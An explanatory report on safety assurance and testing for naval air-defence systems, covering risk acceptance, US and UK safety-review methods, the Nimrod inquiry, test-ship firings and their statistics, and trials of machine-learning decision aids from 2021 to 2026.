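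Suppose blocked arcs exclude 90% of friendly passes and the second identity check cuts the remaining risk almost fourfold. The chance of an accident then falls to about 0.26%, which is still rated "high" risk. If narrower firing conditions also exclude two-thirds of the friendly aircraft that met the earlier ones, the chance falls to about 0.09%, and the rating drops from "high" to "serious".

The programme must then show that each control works. Testers could turn the ship with the gun unloaded and check that the blocked arc stays over the corridor, or cut the power to the IFF set and see which checks still work. A representative of the users must formally agree before an official accepts a serious or high risk. Later accidents can raise a risk's rating.

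The arithmetic is much less certain than it looks. If the first figure were one in 100 instead of one in 1,000, the improved design would be high risk again. The analysis is most useful for finding shared causes and missing controls, which does not require exact figures.

### The navy's safety board

Three carrier fires between 1966 and 1969 killed 206 people and led the US Navy to create a comprehensive ordnance safety programme. The Navy set up its Weapon System Explosives Safety Review Board in 1967 after two major accidents, according to slides presented to the NDIA, an American defence industry association. The board reviews how programmes identify, reduce and accept safety risks.

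In the late 1980s the board began to set up expert panels. One examines the analysis and testing of safety-critical software and firmware in weapons, and another examines fuzes and similar devices. According to Soto's account of the fuze panel, a programme submits its evidence 21 days before a formal review, including a fault tree and an independent assessment of it. The panel questions the programme for up to six hours, discusses the case privately for at least two more, and drafts findings, which become final only when the board accepts them.

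The board reviews a weapon repeatedly as it develops. Design reviews, tests, production, deployment and accidents are among the events that trigger a board review, according to slides by the Naval Ordnance Safety and Security Activity, the navy office that houses the board. When several services share a weapon, a Department of Defense manual requires their boards to work together and issue one set of findings.

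The board can withhold its approval and keep a finding open until the programme answers it satisfactorily, but Soto does not describe an absolute veto. If a design fails a requirement, the programme can measure the remaining risk and ask the appropriate official to accept it. The board's main power is therefore to ensure that any decision to accept the risk is explicit and made by a named official.

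Panel members usually work in navy laboratories, so they have technical knowledge and some independence from the programme they are reviewing, but not from the navy. Their findings on combat systems are rarely public, so outside critics can seldom examine them.

### The British safety case

Britain asks for a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. The Ministry of Defence's Defence Standard 00-056, *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023), sets out the requirements for contractors. Under separate ministry guidance, the case should also show that tests and trials already under way can proceed safely.

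For the friendly-aircraft hazard, the main claim might be that the ship is acceptably unlikely to hit a friendly aircraft in a named area and mode, with a trained crew. Supporting claims would cover the blocked arcs, the identity checks and the time available to stop a shot. Each would need evidence, such as a trial of the arcs during a turn. If the ship moved to a busier area, part of the argument would no longer apply, even if the equipment was unchanged. Commanders who use equipment in a way the original case did not cover may need a separate operating safety case.

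The safety case must show that risks to life are tolerable and "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). If a risk is intolerable, the ministry must reduce it whatever the cost. For risks below that level, it must keep adding controls until the next one would cost grossly more than its benefit justifies. A contractor supplies evidence, but only an accountable person can judge whether the risk meets this test.

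Suppose a £2 million control cuts the chance of a wrong engagement from 1% to 0.1%, and the ministry values preventing a death at £2 million. If the likely victim is a two-seat aircraft, the control saves an average of 0.018 lives, worth £36,000. It costs about 55 times that, which most people would call grossly disproportionate. If the likely victim is an airliner with 290 people, the control saves an average of 2.6 lives, worth about £5.2 million, and the ministry should buy it. Both accidents would fall in the same severity column of the American matrix.

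The American and British methods overlap. MIL-STD-882E also tells programmes to reduce risk as far as cost, schedule and performance allow, and British munitions rules also provide for independent technical evaluation. An American programme must complete the required work and get the remaining risk accepted. The main difference is that in the British system somebody must also explain why another safeguard would not be worth its cost. The British standard also applies to equipment bought from abroad, so American paperwork is enough only if it provides equivalent evidence.

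### Nimrod and the paper safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, led an independent inquiry. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), he concluded that escaped fuel had probably ignited on a hot air duct, a danger that had been in the design for decades.

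The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence team prepared the Nimrod's safety case between 2001 and 2005, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. Haddon-Cave found that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. The people involved assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for over 30 years, so they treated the work as documenting what they already believed. BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified.

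A navy could make the same mistake with an automatic gun. Decades with few reported accidents would sound reassuring in a safety case, even if the gun had spent very few hours in automatic mode near friendly aircraft.

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep the method. He proposed renaming the documents "risk cases", making them shorter and easier to understand, and having people who knew the aircraft write them. The government created the Military Aviation Authority in 2010 to regulate military flying. It later set up the Defence Safety Authority, which regulates safety across the armed forces and investigates accidents. The Ministry of Defence's safety guide describes a "duty holder" as a named person with particular responsibility for operating a system safely.

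These reforms make it harder for people to assume that someone else has checked. They do less to counter bias, because a team that needs approval to put a weapon into service will still tend to look for evidence that supports approval. Assigning a reviewer to find the weakest claim in the safety case would address this more directly than shortening the document.

The criticism applies to the American method too. An overconfident team can wrongly rate a hazard "improbable" in a risk matrix as easily as it can write a bad argument, and the matrix records less of the reasoning for others to challenge. A safety case is better in this respect, provided that independent critics can read it and have the authority to delay approval.

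### What changes with a learned component

A speaker told an NDIA conference in 2023 that MIL-STD-882E contained no guidance on artificial intelligence or machine learning. The Department of Defense's web page *System Safety Engineering* says that the discipline needs further development to deal with AI and autonomy. The difficulty comes from the existing methods' assumptions about software.

These methods assume that engineers can write complete requirements. This was never quite true, since nobody wrote Patriot's criteria with a returning Tornado in mind. But reviewers could read those criteria and object that they were too broad. When a component learns to recognise friendly aircraft from examples, much of the requirement is implicit in the training data. If the data omit a type of aircraft, a flight path or a kind of weather, the omission is not obvious from the specification.

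The top software grade also requires analysis of the code, on the assumption that a reviewer can trace how a condition leads to a decision. A neural network's code mostly describes how to multiply and add numbers, and its behaviour depends on thousands or millions of values set in training. A reviewer can therefore check every line and still not know which aircraft the network will classify as hostile. Engineers can surround the network with limits written in ordinary code, such as a blocked firing arc, and analyse those in the usual way.

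Updates are difficult because safety evidence applies to a particular version of the software. When engineers change one written rule, they can usually trace which functions use it and focus new tests on those. Retraining a neural network can change its response to any input, so unless engineers can show that the effects are limited, they have to repeat the safety tests for the whole component, including tests of the rare cases that were hardest to collect.

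## Live firings, the unmanned test ship and simulation

Test firings at sea are expensive because each can use up a target and one or more defensive missiles. The US Navy therefore holds a small number of them and uses the results to check a simulation, which then runs many more attacks at little cost. The Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E) oversees this work. DOT&E's *Air Warfare (AW) Ship Self-Defense Enterprise* describes three phases, used mostly for aircraft carriers and amphibious ships. First, targets that imitate anti-ship missiles attack an unmanned test ship, which carries the combat system of the ship class under test. Similar targets then attack a crewed ship of that class, usually the first one built. In the last phase, the simulation runs attacks by computer models of real enemy missiles.

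### A destroyer without a crew

The test ship is the former USS Paul F. Foster, a destroyer that the navy retired in 2003. The navy replaced the ship's steering and engine controls with computerised ones that people can operate remotely, according to Almeida's *USS Paul F. Foster (DD 964)* (2010). During a firing, a team ashore at Port Hueneme, California, controls both the ship and its weapons by radio and fibre-optic links, as explained in *Test and Evaluation Aboard the Test Ship* by NAVSEA, the navy command responsible for ships and their combat systems.

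The targets aim at a barge stacked with shipping crates, which the Foster tows 150 feet (46 m) behind it, according to Popular Science's *Navy Dronifies Ship For Target Practice*. When a target is 5 km away, the directions to the barge and to the ship differ by at most about half a degree, so the ship's sensors detect something much like a real attack. At 500 m the difference can reach about five degrees, which makes the test less realistic.

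Safety rules prevent the navy from staging such close attacks on a ship with people aboard. *Navy Shipbuilding* (2026), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, omits the specific limits because the Pentagon restricts that information. The general reason for the rules is that the crew would have almost no time to turn a faulty target away. A target flying at 300 m/s that survives a close-in gun's first bullets at 1,440 m is less than five seconds from the ship.

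One common target, the BQM-177A, flies at over 0.9 times the speed of sound and less than 10 feet above the sea, according to Defense Daily. It can carry devices that imitate a real missile's radio and heat emissions. Another, the GQM-163, is supersonic. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report*, published in March 2026, lists several ways in which these targets fall short of real missiles. The GQM-163 needs to swerve, dive more steeply and fly further. Both targets need better electronic warfare equipment, and the navy also needs a way to imitate missiles that switch from subsonic to supersonic flight. The navy is working on some of these improvements.

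In one firing, the ship carried the self-defence system of the new aircraft carrier USS Gerald R. Ford. The system located, classified, tracked and engaged two targets that simulated a raid on the carrier, Naval Technology reported. To reconstruct a firing like this, testers need records of where every object was at each moment and of the messages that passed between the system's components. With both, they can tell whether a target got through because the radar detected it late, the software was slow to assign a weapon, or the interceptor missed. DOT&E wants test ranges to collect these records more consistently.

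The test ship is better suited to testing equipment than crews. Its operators are safe ashore and know that an attack is coming, while the watch on USS Stark in 1987 did not expect one. Firings against a crewed ship also test the sailors, but safety rules exclude the closest attacks, so the last few seconds are not realistic.

### How much a few firings can show

By April 2022 the navy had completed three operational firing events for the Ford's system on the test ship, according to DOT&E, which put the results in a classified report. Even if each event was a single attack and the system defeated all three, this would be weak evidence, because a system that failed half the time would have a one in eight chance of defeating three attacks in a row.

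The general calculation starts from the chance of seeing no failures. If a system fails with probability f and the firings are independent, its chance of getting through n firings without a failure is (1 − f)^n. The highest failure rate still compatible with a perfect record, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Firings without a failure | Highest compatible failure rate |
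|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

After twenty firings without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence. If one of the twenty fails, that upper limit rises to about 22%. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 299 firings without a failure, far more than a navy can afford for each ship class and each type of missile.

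The limits in the table are also optimistic, because they treat all firings as repeats of one test, when the targets, weather and software versions differ. Ten successes against subsonic targets and ten against supersonic ones support an upper limit of 14% on the failure rate for that mixture, but only 26% for either type alone. Testers can reduce this problem by planning the combinations of conditions in advance, so that a statistical model can use every firing to estimate the effect of each condition. This works only if the model's assumptions about how the conditions interact are roughly right.

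Supplies also limit the number of firings. In its fiscal year 2022 review, DOT&E warned that the navy might not have enough spare missiles of one discontinued type to test later carriers and amphibious ships.

### How firings validate a simulation

Before testers can use a simulation to judge a weapon, they have to check that the program works as its designers intended (verification) and compare its results with the real world (validation). An official then decides whether the simulation is good enough for a particular use (accreditation). GAO notes that since December 2024, Pentagon policy has required testers to estimate the uncertainty in a simulation's results statistically and has forbidden accreditation until verification and validation are complete.

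To validate a simulation of a ship's defences, testers can recreate a real firing in it, with the same target path, weather and equipment settings. They run it many times because radar noise and small differences in missile flight change the outcome. If the simulated radar first detects the target at between 17 and 20 km in 90% of runs, but the real radar detected it at 14 km, the simulation has probably left something out. A real detection at 18 km would be consistent with the simulation, but also with many slightly wrong ones. Comparing each stage of the engagement is more useful than comparing only the final hit or miss, because two errors can cancel out. For example, a simulated radar that detects targets too early can compensate for a simulated missile that is too slow.

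Once the simulation is accredited, it can run attacks that would be too dangerous or expensive to stage. If it runs 10,000 attacks and the ship defeats 95% of them, the statistical margin of error is only about 0.4 percentage points either way. But this margin covers only random variation between runs. If the simulated radar detects targets at too great a range, the error affects all 10,000 runs, and more runs will not reveal it.

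The simulation's model of the enemy can also be wrong. DOT&E reported that the intelligence agencies had validated only two threat models in recent programmes for ships' electronic warfare equipment. Testers can fire at imitation missiles to check that the simulated ship behaves like the real one, but these firings cannot confirm a model of a foreign missile that the testers have never been able to fly.

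### Defeating every missile in an attack

The navy uses the simulation mainly to estimate the probability of raid annihilation, which is the chance that a ship defeats every missile in an attack. If it defeats each missile with probability p and the results are independent, its chance against n missiles is p^n. For four missiles, each defeated 95% of the time, this is

0.95⁴ = 81%

To have a 95% chance of defeating all four missiles, the ship would need to defeat each one 98.7% of the time. Twenty perfect firings against single missiles are too few to show this, because they are compatible with a failure rate of 14% per missile, which would give the ship only a 55% chance of defeating all four.

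In a real attack the results are not independent, because all four missiles face the same radar, software and crew. Suppose a software fault leaves the ship defenceless in 3% of attacks, and the ship stops 97.9% of missiles in the rest. On average it still stops 95% of missiles. Its chance of stopping all four rises to about 89%, because the failures are concentrated in a few attacks. But the chance that all four get through also rises, from about six in a million to 3%.

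Missiles that arrive together can also overload a ship's defences, because the ship has a limited number of radars to guide its interceptors and each engagement takes time. If its chance of success is 95% against the first missile but falls to 92%, 88% and 80% against the next three, its chance of stopping all four is only 62%. Tests with one target at a time would measure only the 95%. Testers therefore need some firings with several targets at once, like the two-target raid for the Ford, and a simulation that represents shared faults and limited equipment.

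### Aegis in the March 2026 report

DOT&E considers a system effective if ordinary sailors can accomplish their mission with it, and suitable if it is reliable, available and safe enough for regular service. The Aegis findings in the March 2026 report cover the fiscal year that ended in September 2025.

DOT&E's *Aegis Modernization Program* describes Capability Package 22-1, a recent version of the software, as "not currently operationally suitable" because of concerns about its reliability and availability. Operational tests also continued to find problems with hardware reliability and software stability in the Aegis display system and the SPY-1 radar. Stable software keeps running without crashing, freezing or needing a restart. DOT&E does not publish how often the software fails or what the crew sees when it does.

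Shared faults like these can disable a whole defence at once. If a system is unavailable 3% of the time, its chance of stopping a surprise attack cannot exceed 97%, however good its missiles are. Display faults could also contribute to a wrong engagement, because a frozen or missing display would prevent a crew from checking their beliefs against it, as the crew of USS Vincennes could have done. DOT&E does not publicly link the current faults to any wrong engagement.

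In March 2025 testers also held tracking exercises on the cruiser USS Chosin. In some of them, Chosin exchanged radar data with the destroyer USS Mustin through the Cooperative Engagement Capability network. The exercises revealed performance problems in both Aegis and the network. Faults in Chosin's hull, machinery and electrical equipment then ended the test early.

Aegis's effectiveness is harder to establish from public documents. The assessment of Capability Package 22-1 is classified, and DOT&E had too little data to judge either the related versions as a group or Baseline 10, the newest version. The navy received its first destroyer with Baseline 10 in June 2023 but does not expect to finish operational testing or accredit the simulation until the 2028 fiscal year, at least four years later.

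Aegis was not unusual in this respect. DOT&E could judge the suitability of 13 weapon and information systems that year, and it found three (23%) suitable, compared with 48% over the previous nine years. With a sample this small, chance alone would produce three or fewer about 6% of the time even if the true share were still 48%.

### The carrier's missing firings

American carriers and amphibious ships use the Ship Self-Defense System. In 2001, Thomas and colleagues described its rules for opening a track. The version on the Ford shows how a simulation can be left without the evidence it depends on.

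The navy had planned to use ten firings from tests of the destroyer USS Zumwalt to validate the radar in the Ford's simulation, because the two ships had the same type of radar. It then modified the Zumwalt's radar so much that the results no longer applied to the Ford. DOT&E's *Ship Self-Defense System (SSDS) Mk 2 Integrated Combat Systems* warned that this loss might prevent a full assessment of the carrier's defences against anti-ship missiles.

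The remaining firings were planned aboard the Ford itself. According to DOT&E's March 2026 report, *CVN 78 Gerald R. Ford-Class Nuclear Aircraft Carrier*, unplanned maintenance prevented them in early 2025, and the navy had not yet rescheduled them. Although the Ford had first deployed in May 2023, DOT&E still lacked the data to determine whether the ship was effective, and the navy had not funded most of the fixes for faults identified in 2022.

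Other ships have deployed with less testing. DOT&E reported that the navy did not fund the tests planned for a group of older amphibious ships, which deployed after their upgraded system had completed one of nine planned operational tests. The other eight were still unscheduled in the 2024 fiscal year. The captain of a ship with an untested defence has less basis for deciding when to trust its automatic mode, though the defence may still work well. Deploying early can still be reasonable if a fleet urgently needs ships.

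The next major version of the system, Baseline 12, changes the engagement doctrine and the way the software schedules weapons. The navy plans to begin operational tests of Baseline 12 on the test ship in fiscal year 2027. It now expects to retire the ship in 2029, so a two-year delay could leave the new version without the ship its test plan requires.

### An ageing ship and scattered data

GAO's auditors visited the Foster during repairs in November 2024 and found it in poor condition after nearly 50 years of service. It had not been in a dry dock since 2012, and its propeller shafts are the last of their kind. Corrosion had weakened the hull so much that repair crews often used composite patches instead of welding, which could have caused more damage. The tops of several tanks had holes, and once, cleaning a tank with low-pressure water made another.

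The remote-control system was also unreliable. Communication errors between the control console and the steering sometimes left operators with only partial control of the ship. A navy official told GAO that an upgrade was planned and that crews had procedures for regaining control before the ship became dangerous. Repairs ended in May 2025, but maintenance officials still saw a significant risk that the ship would not operate effectively through 2029.

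Navy officials disagreed about whether they would need a test ship after the 2029 fiscal year. Acquisition officials said they had no requirement for one. Operational testers said the need would continue, because close attacks on crewed ships would remain too dangerous and simulations would still need real firings to validate them. The testers have the stronger case, since GAO found that the requirement ends in 2029 largely because the navy expects to finish its current tests by then and newer programmes have not yet written theirs. Finding a replacement became harder in October 2024, when the Secretary of the Navy extended the service of the five destroyers that had been candidates.

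The auditors also criticised how the navy manages its digital tools. Each shipbuilding programme pays for its own models and data storage, and has little reason to maintain them for others once its own tests are finished. Officials from seven programmes told GAO that they lacked a single authoritative source of data covering a ship's whole life. Staff shipped hard drives between sites, repeated measurements and sometimes lost data. Some travelled across the country for tests and found that the equipment wasn't ready.

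If data needed for a simulation are lost, the navy may have to repeat a firing it has already paid for. A well-maintained model can save money. GAO describes one, unnamed in the public report, that became accurate enough after decades of steady funding to cut live tests by at least half.

The auditors made three recommendations, and GAO published the navy's reply of September 2025:

| GAO's recommendation | Navy's response |
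|---|---|
| Include representatives of the fleet consistently in the teams that plan tests | Disagreed, because active-duty sailors in its test organisation already represent the fleet; but the next test manual will recommend inviting fleet representatives |
| Decide how to maintain the ability to test self-defence systems | Partly agreed; it needs a retired destroyer as a replacement and accepts that there may be a gap |
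| Make a cohesive plan for investing in digital test infrastructure | Agreed, without giving details |

In July 2026 GAO still listed all three recommendations as open. The navy's objection to the first is partly reasonable, because the sailors on its test teams have operational experience. But officials from fleet organisations told GAO they were little involved in planning tests and were not well informed about the results.

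### Tests with aircraft that should not be shot down

Probability of raid annihilation measures only what happens to real threats. A system that fired at every approaching object could score very well, provided it did not run out of time or ammunition, even if it could also shoot down an airliner. As with the early Phalanx trials, the published measures cover missed threats much more fully than wrong engagements.

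DOT&E's public articles on Aegis and ship self-defence give no rate of wrong engagements and describe no firing with friendly or civilian aircraft nearby. The tracking exercises with Chosin and Mustin are the most relevant tests, because a false or duplicated track can lead to a misidentification, but DOT&E does not describe what traffic was present. Tests aboard the Ford in July 2022 used drones and fast boats to represent threats. The March 2026 report lists the aerial targets that testers need, all of which represent enemies. It also calls for ranges that can generate neutral traffic, but for testing cyber operations.

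This means that nobody outside the navy can use the published results to estimate how often a ship's combat system would engage the wrong aircraft. The navy may still test with harmless aircraft. Its detailed test plans are not public, and crews may practise identification in exercises that DOT&E does not report.

A crew could test a whole combat system near ordinary air traffic without endangering anyone, as with an unloaded Phalanx, by disconnecting the weapons and recording each time the system would have fired. To show with 95% confidence that the system would wrongly decide to fire on fewer than one in 100,000 harmless tracks, the ship would need about 300,000 such tracks without an error. At 1,000 tracks a day this would take 300 days, which several ships could share. The result would be less reassuring if most of the tracks were high-altitude airliners, which are easy to exclude. Testers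 would also need many low, fast approaches by friendly aircraft, and could add more in a simulation once they had validated its models of harmless traffic.

The fleet representatives whom GAO wants on the planning teams could help choose these cases. GAO's argument for including them concerns current threats, but they also know where friendly aircraft fly and how often the aircraft's IFF equipment fails.

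Most of the results needed to judge these systems are classified. The public can learn which tests the navy held or postponed and whether DOT&E had enough data, but usually not how many targets got through or why. GAO's public report also leaves out which ship classes will use the test ship, what the fleet thought of some planned tests, and many of the digital tools' limits.

The navy has a good reason to keep the probability of raid annihilation secret, because an enemy could use it to work out how many missiles to fire. If a ship had an independent 95% chance of stopping each missile, for example, 14 missiles would have a better than even chance of scoring at least one hit. The navy has less reason to hide its rate of wrong engagements. The exact identification criteria could help an enemy disguise a missile as an airliner, but a single overall rate would reveal much less. The navy could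 publish that rate, or at least say whether it measures one, without releasing the criteria.

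## Machine learning in ship defence: trials from 2021 to 2026

In May 2021, two British warships tested new AI software while supersonic missile targets flew towards them. Since then, the British and American navies have tested or ordered several more systems that use, or may use, machine learning. These systems raise alerts, recognise vessels and underwater sounds, or advise on weapons. Neither navy has publicly confirmed that a machine-learning component is allowed to decide by itself to fire. The few public performance figures come mostly from manufacturers.

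### Startle and Sycoiea at sea

The 2021 trial was part of Formidable Shield, a three-week NATO exercise off the Hebrides. On the destroyer HMS Dragon and the frigate HMS Lancaster, Startle monitored the air picture and alerted sailors to possible threats, while Sycoiea ranked the threats and recommended a weapon for each. Scott reports in *RN evaluates AI decision aids as part of 'ASD/FS-21'* that both programs ran on computing infrastructure that the ships' combat systems already used. The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the British defence ministry's research arm, also collected live data during the exercise to improve both programs.

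Startle probably has a learned component. According to IMechE's *Dstl funds artificial intelligence for future Royal Navy operations*, Roke developed it under a £1 million Dstl contract, using a mixture of AI techniques modelled on conditioned fear. In conditioned fear, an animal learns to react to a signal that has previously come before danger. ITPro's *AI will help Royal Navy warships detect combat threats* also describes software that gets better at detecting threats by encountering them. Neither article explains how Roke trained the version on the two ships or whether it kept learning at sea.

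The evidence that Sycoiea uses machine learning is weaker. The navy's press release, reprinted in Naval News' *Royal Navy tests artificial intelligence against supersonic missiles*, describes both programs as "artificial intelligence and machine learning applications". A later Dstl report mentions a neural network and reinforcement learning in two other programs but describes Sycoiea only as using unspecified "AI techniques".

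Everyone the navy quoted was enthusiastic. Leading Seaman Sean Brooks said he had identified missiles faster than usual and could "outwit the operations room". Lancaster's weapon engineer officer found the software "truly impressive", and the navy suggested in its release that Sycoiea helped teams work faster than the most experienced operator. But the navy did not publish the number of targets, the seconds saved or the number of false alarms.

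The exercise included sea-skimming targets flying at about twice the speed of sound, or roughly 680 m/s. At that speed, a missile that appears on radar 27.6 km away arrives in about 41 seconds, and identifying it five seconds sooner lets the ship engage it 3.4 km further out. Brooks's account is some evidence that the software can save time, but weak evidence that it can tell missiles from harmless aircraft. The crew knew that missile targets were coming, so a program that raised an alert for every fast object would also have seemed quick.

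Dstl could have measured the benefit by giving similar crews the same recorded attacks and hours of ordinary traffic, with and without the software, and counting the seconds saved and the false alarms. According to the UK government, its programme manager at Dstl, Alasdair Gilchrist, said the laboratory could already "prove the A.I. works in the labs", but those results are not public either. He valued the trial for putting the software in sailors' hands.

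### What became of the two programs

Sycoiea next appeared in Intelligent Ship, a Dstl project that connected about a dozen AI programs in a simulated warship. *Intelligent Ship Phase 2* (Cooke and Tate, 2023) calls Sycoiea a "research demonstrator" and reports that its developers had extended it from air defence to attacks by ships and submarines. It assesses whether tracks are threats and recommends actions, which an operator can accept or veto, depending on the automation mode. The word "veto" suggests that in some modes a recommendation goes ahead unless the operator objects, as in the supervised automatic mode of a close-in gun, though the weapons in these tests were simulated.

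The project also had to handle conflicting recommendations from different programs. For example, Sycoiea might recommend a turn to give a weapon a clear shot while the navigation program recommends holding course to avoid a collision. Another program weighed the conflicting advice and recommended a course of action to the operator. This is a real problem for warships. In 1987, USS Stark never turned to give its Phalanx a clear shot.

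In the final experiment, experienced officers worked through short scenarios that included air defence and damage control. In some runs the programs advised them separately, and in others the programs also shared information with one another. Connecting the programs made the officers feel less rushed and may have reduced their mental effort. But in the planning and transit scenarios it seemed to reduce their awareness of the situation, and they became less inclined to trust the software.

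Cooke and Tate treat these results as indicative only, because there were five runs and few officers. The officers also did the connected runs first, so they may have understood the situation better in the later runs because they had practised. Practice would not explain why they felt less rushed in the earlier, connected runs, which makes that result somewhat more convincing. If both effects are real, the software made the work easier but left the officers less able to notice its mistakes.

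The officers also kept asking each other aloud whether the system was carrying out its tasks, because many automatic processes gave them little confirmation. Engineers built a display to confirm that it was, but the servers could not run it alongside the other programs during the final experiment. The programs handled times, headings and positions inconsistently, so engineers wrote temporary fixes. The Patriot failure at Dhahran in 1991 had shown that inconsistent times can be dangerous. Cooke and Tate acknowledge that nobody had yet considered safety approval in detail.

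Dstl planned to use the findings to help design future command systems, such as the one for the proposed Type 83 warship, according to Naval News' *UK looks to explore human-autonomy teams for naval C2*. A third phase, due to finish in January 2025, focused on the people responsible for decisions and again used simulated air defence.

There is no public confirmation that Startle or Sycoiea entered regular service. In its announcement, Roke said it hoped the 2021 trial would support "a deployable capability". In April 2024 Lord Stevens of Birmingham cited both programs in the House of Lords as examples of the navy's use of AI in air defence, but he did not say that any ship relied on them (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems Committee Report Debate*, 2024).

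Later announcements do not settle the question. In January 2025 the ministry announced an upgrade of the navy's combat systems, whose functions include threat evaluation and weapon assignment, according to ASDNews' *Threat Detection Systems on Royal Navy Warships Upgraded* (2025). The upgrade may not include Sycoiea, since written rules can also perform these functions. In February 2026 a defence minister described the navy's AI work, including a new targeting organisation, exercises with allies and work with the ministry's AI specialists, but he named neither program in the answer quoted in West's *Royal Navy outlines AI drive to speed targeting cycle*.

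### American decision aids and Aegis updates

The US Navy wants to replace its separate combat systems with the Integrated Combat System, one set of software that can run on different ships' computers. In February 2023 Rear Admiral Fred Pyle, the navy's director of surface warfare, said it would let a group of ships act as a single system. Their computers would compare positions, remaining missiles and other factors, then propose a joint plan. *How the US Navy is creating the ‘nirvana of one combat system’* (Eckstein, 2023) reports that decision aids were central to the idea, which was still a concept.

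By 28 May 2026 Lockheed Martin, which develops Aegis, had delivered the first version of the software that supports the new system. This does not show that the decision aids are working or that they learn from data. Choosing which ship should fire at which missile can be done without machine learning, because it is a matching problem and the stable-marriage method described earlier solves such problems with written rules.

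American ships have also fought real attacks while their software was changing. On 19 October 2023 the destroyer USS Carney shot down three cruise missiles launched from Yemen. The navy then set up a round-the-clock watch to support ships in the area. Crews sent accounts of each engagement, along with data from their radars and combat systems. Navy analysts, Lockheed Martin and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory used these to look for better tactics and settings, and for faults that new software could fix.

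By March 2024 the navy had installed changes to Aegis on some ships in the region, after other ships had tested them in training. *US Navy making Aegis updates, training changes based on Houthi attacks* (Eckstein, 2024) quotes Rear Admiral Wilson Marks, who led the work, as saying the changes had brought "a significant increase in capability", particularly against drones. He would not describe the changes, for security reasons, and gave no figures.

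Nothing he described requires machine learning. People studied the data and engineers changed the software, so Aegis could have improved without any learned component. The work was fairly quick, with working updates publicly reported about five months after Carney's first engagement.

### Sonar, cameras and missile identification

Lockheed Martin's SensorMAX uses machine learning to analyse underwater sound, contributing to ship defence by helping crews find submarines. In July 2026 the US Navy tried it on two MH-60R helicopters during the Rim of the Pacific exercise off Hawaii. The helicopters dropped sonobuoys, floating microphones that radio underwater sounds back, and SensorMAX helped the crews identify the sounds.

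When the system detects a new sound, operators on the ground label it, retrain the model and send an update to the helicopter by encrypted radio link. Each retraining takes less than five minutes, according to Lockheed Martin (2026). A crew can monitor eight sonobuoys at once, twice as many as with older equipment.

The main published result comes from an earlier test against a standard training target. Richard Whitfield, an engineer at the company, told Fabey in *AI-enhanced sonar system proves effective in naval exercise* that SensorMAX had cut the time to initial detection by seven and a half minutes. The team had expected a cut of about five minutes. Whitfield considered the system ready for real operations. Navy officials would not discuss their plans.

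Whitfield did not say how long detection normally takes, so it is unclear whether a saving of seven and a half minutes is large or small. He also did not give the number of runs or the false-alarm rate. A more sensitive threshold detects a submarine sooner but also triggers more false alarms from whales and fishing boats. Monitoring more sonobuoys increases false alarms too. If each sonobuoy produced one every two hours, four would produce two an hour and eight would produce four. Lockheed Martin says that the exercise "proves" SensorMAX is faster and more effective than traditional methods, but it has not published a comparison to support this.

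In October 2026 the US Navy ordered Applied Intuition's Intelligent Perception System, a machine-learning system, for five destroyers. It uses cameras and infrared sensors to detect, track and classify other vessels, and warns sailors on the bridge about those on a dangerous course. Naval Today's *Five Arleigh Burke-class destroyers to get AI vessel detection tech* (2026) describes no link to weapons and gives no accuracy figures. Applied Intuition trained its models partly on thousands of hours of recordings from an earlier navy project, and can send new versions to ships at sea.

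The system's main use is safe navigation, but it also shows its classifications in the combat information centre, where the crew directs the ship's weapons. The cameras control no weapon, but a wrong label could still influence a decision to fire, as the F-14 label did on USS Vincennes in 1988. The cameras could also help the crew by providing evidence that does not depend on radar.

In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology, invited companies to propose AI that combines radar, satellite images, video and intelligence reports into a constantly updated picture of missile and space threats. According to the invitation, quoted in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026), existing tools "struggle to distinguish closely spaced objects" and to keep their models of threats current. The project is not specific to ships,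 but ships' crews have the same difficulty telling objects apart when a missile breaks up or releases decoys near its warhead.

### Whether any of these systems may fire

Of these trials, a BAE Systems demonstration in November 2026 came closest to automatic firing. The company's Nautomate software steered a 14-metre fast boat and controlled a remotely operated gun. A person identified the target and authorised the attack, and the software then aimed and fired only at that target. The company told Bahtic (2026), in *BAE Systems tests autonomous weapon control on retrofitted fast boat*, that the software hit the target from about a kilometre away, while a former Royal Marine working the gun by hand had to move in to about 500 metres for similar results.

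This is good evidence of accurate aiming, but it doesn't test for misidentification, because a person chose the target. The boat was also attacking a target rather than defending a warship.

| System | Does it learn from data? | Role in firing | Published results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Startle | Probably | Alerts the crew | Praise from the 2021 trial, no measurements |
| Sycoiea | Unclear | Recommends weapons; an operator can accept or veto | Workload, awareness and trust in a simulated ship, alongside other programs |
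| Integrated Combat System decision aids | Not disclosed | Intended to help people choose | None |
| Aegis updates, 2023–2024 | No sign of it | Changes undisclosed; Aegis already had a supervised automatic mode | An admiral's general assessment |
| SensorMAX | Yes | Helps identify submarines | Detection 7.5 minutes sooner in a company account |
| Intelligent Perception System | Yes | None described | None on accuracy |
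| Nautomate | Not disclosed | Aims and fires after a person authorises it | Hits from about 1 km |

Official assurances about human control can leave out an indirect route to automatic firing. Suppose a learned component labels a track hostile, and the combat system has a rule to engage any hostile track within ten miles. In supervised automatic mode, the system would then fire because of the learned label. A navy could truthfully say that its AI never fires, even though the AI in effect chose the target. Neither navy has said whether a learned label can satisfy a condition for automatic fire, which would be more informative than such an assurance.

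### Too few real attacks to learn from

A learned component must be trained on examples, and navies have few recordings of real attacks. American forces had destroyed at least 19 anti-ship missiles around the Red Sea by the end of January 2024. If each had left one good radar recording, engineers could have trained a model on 14 and tested it on the other five. Even if the model recognised all five, its true miss rate could be as high as 45%, with 95% confidence. All 19 missiles also came from one enemy in one region, so the test would show little about missiles elsewhere.

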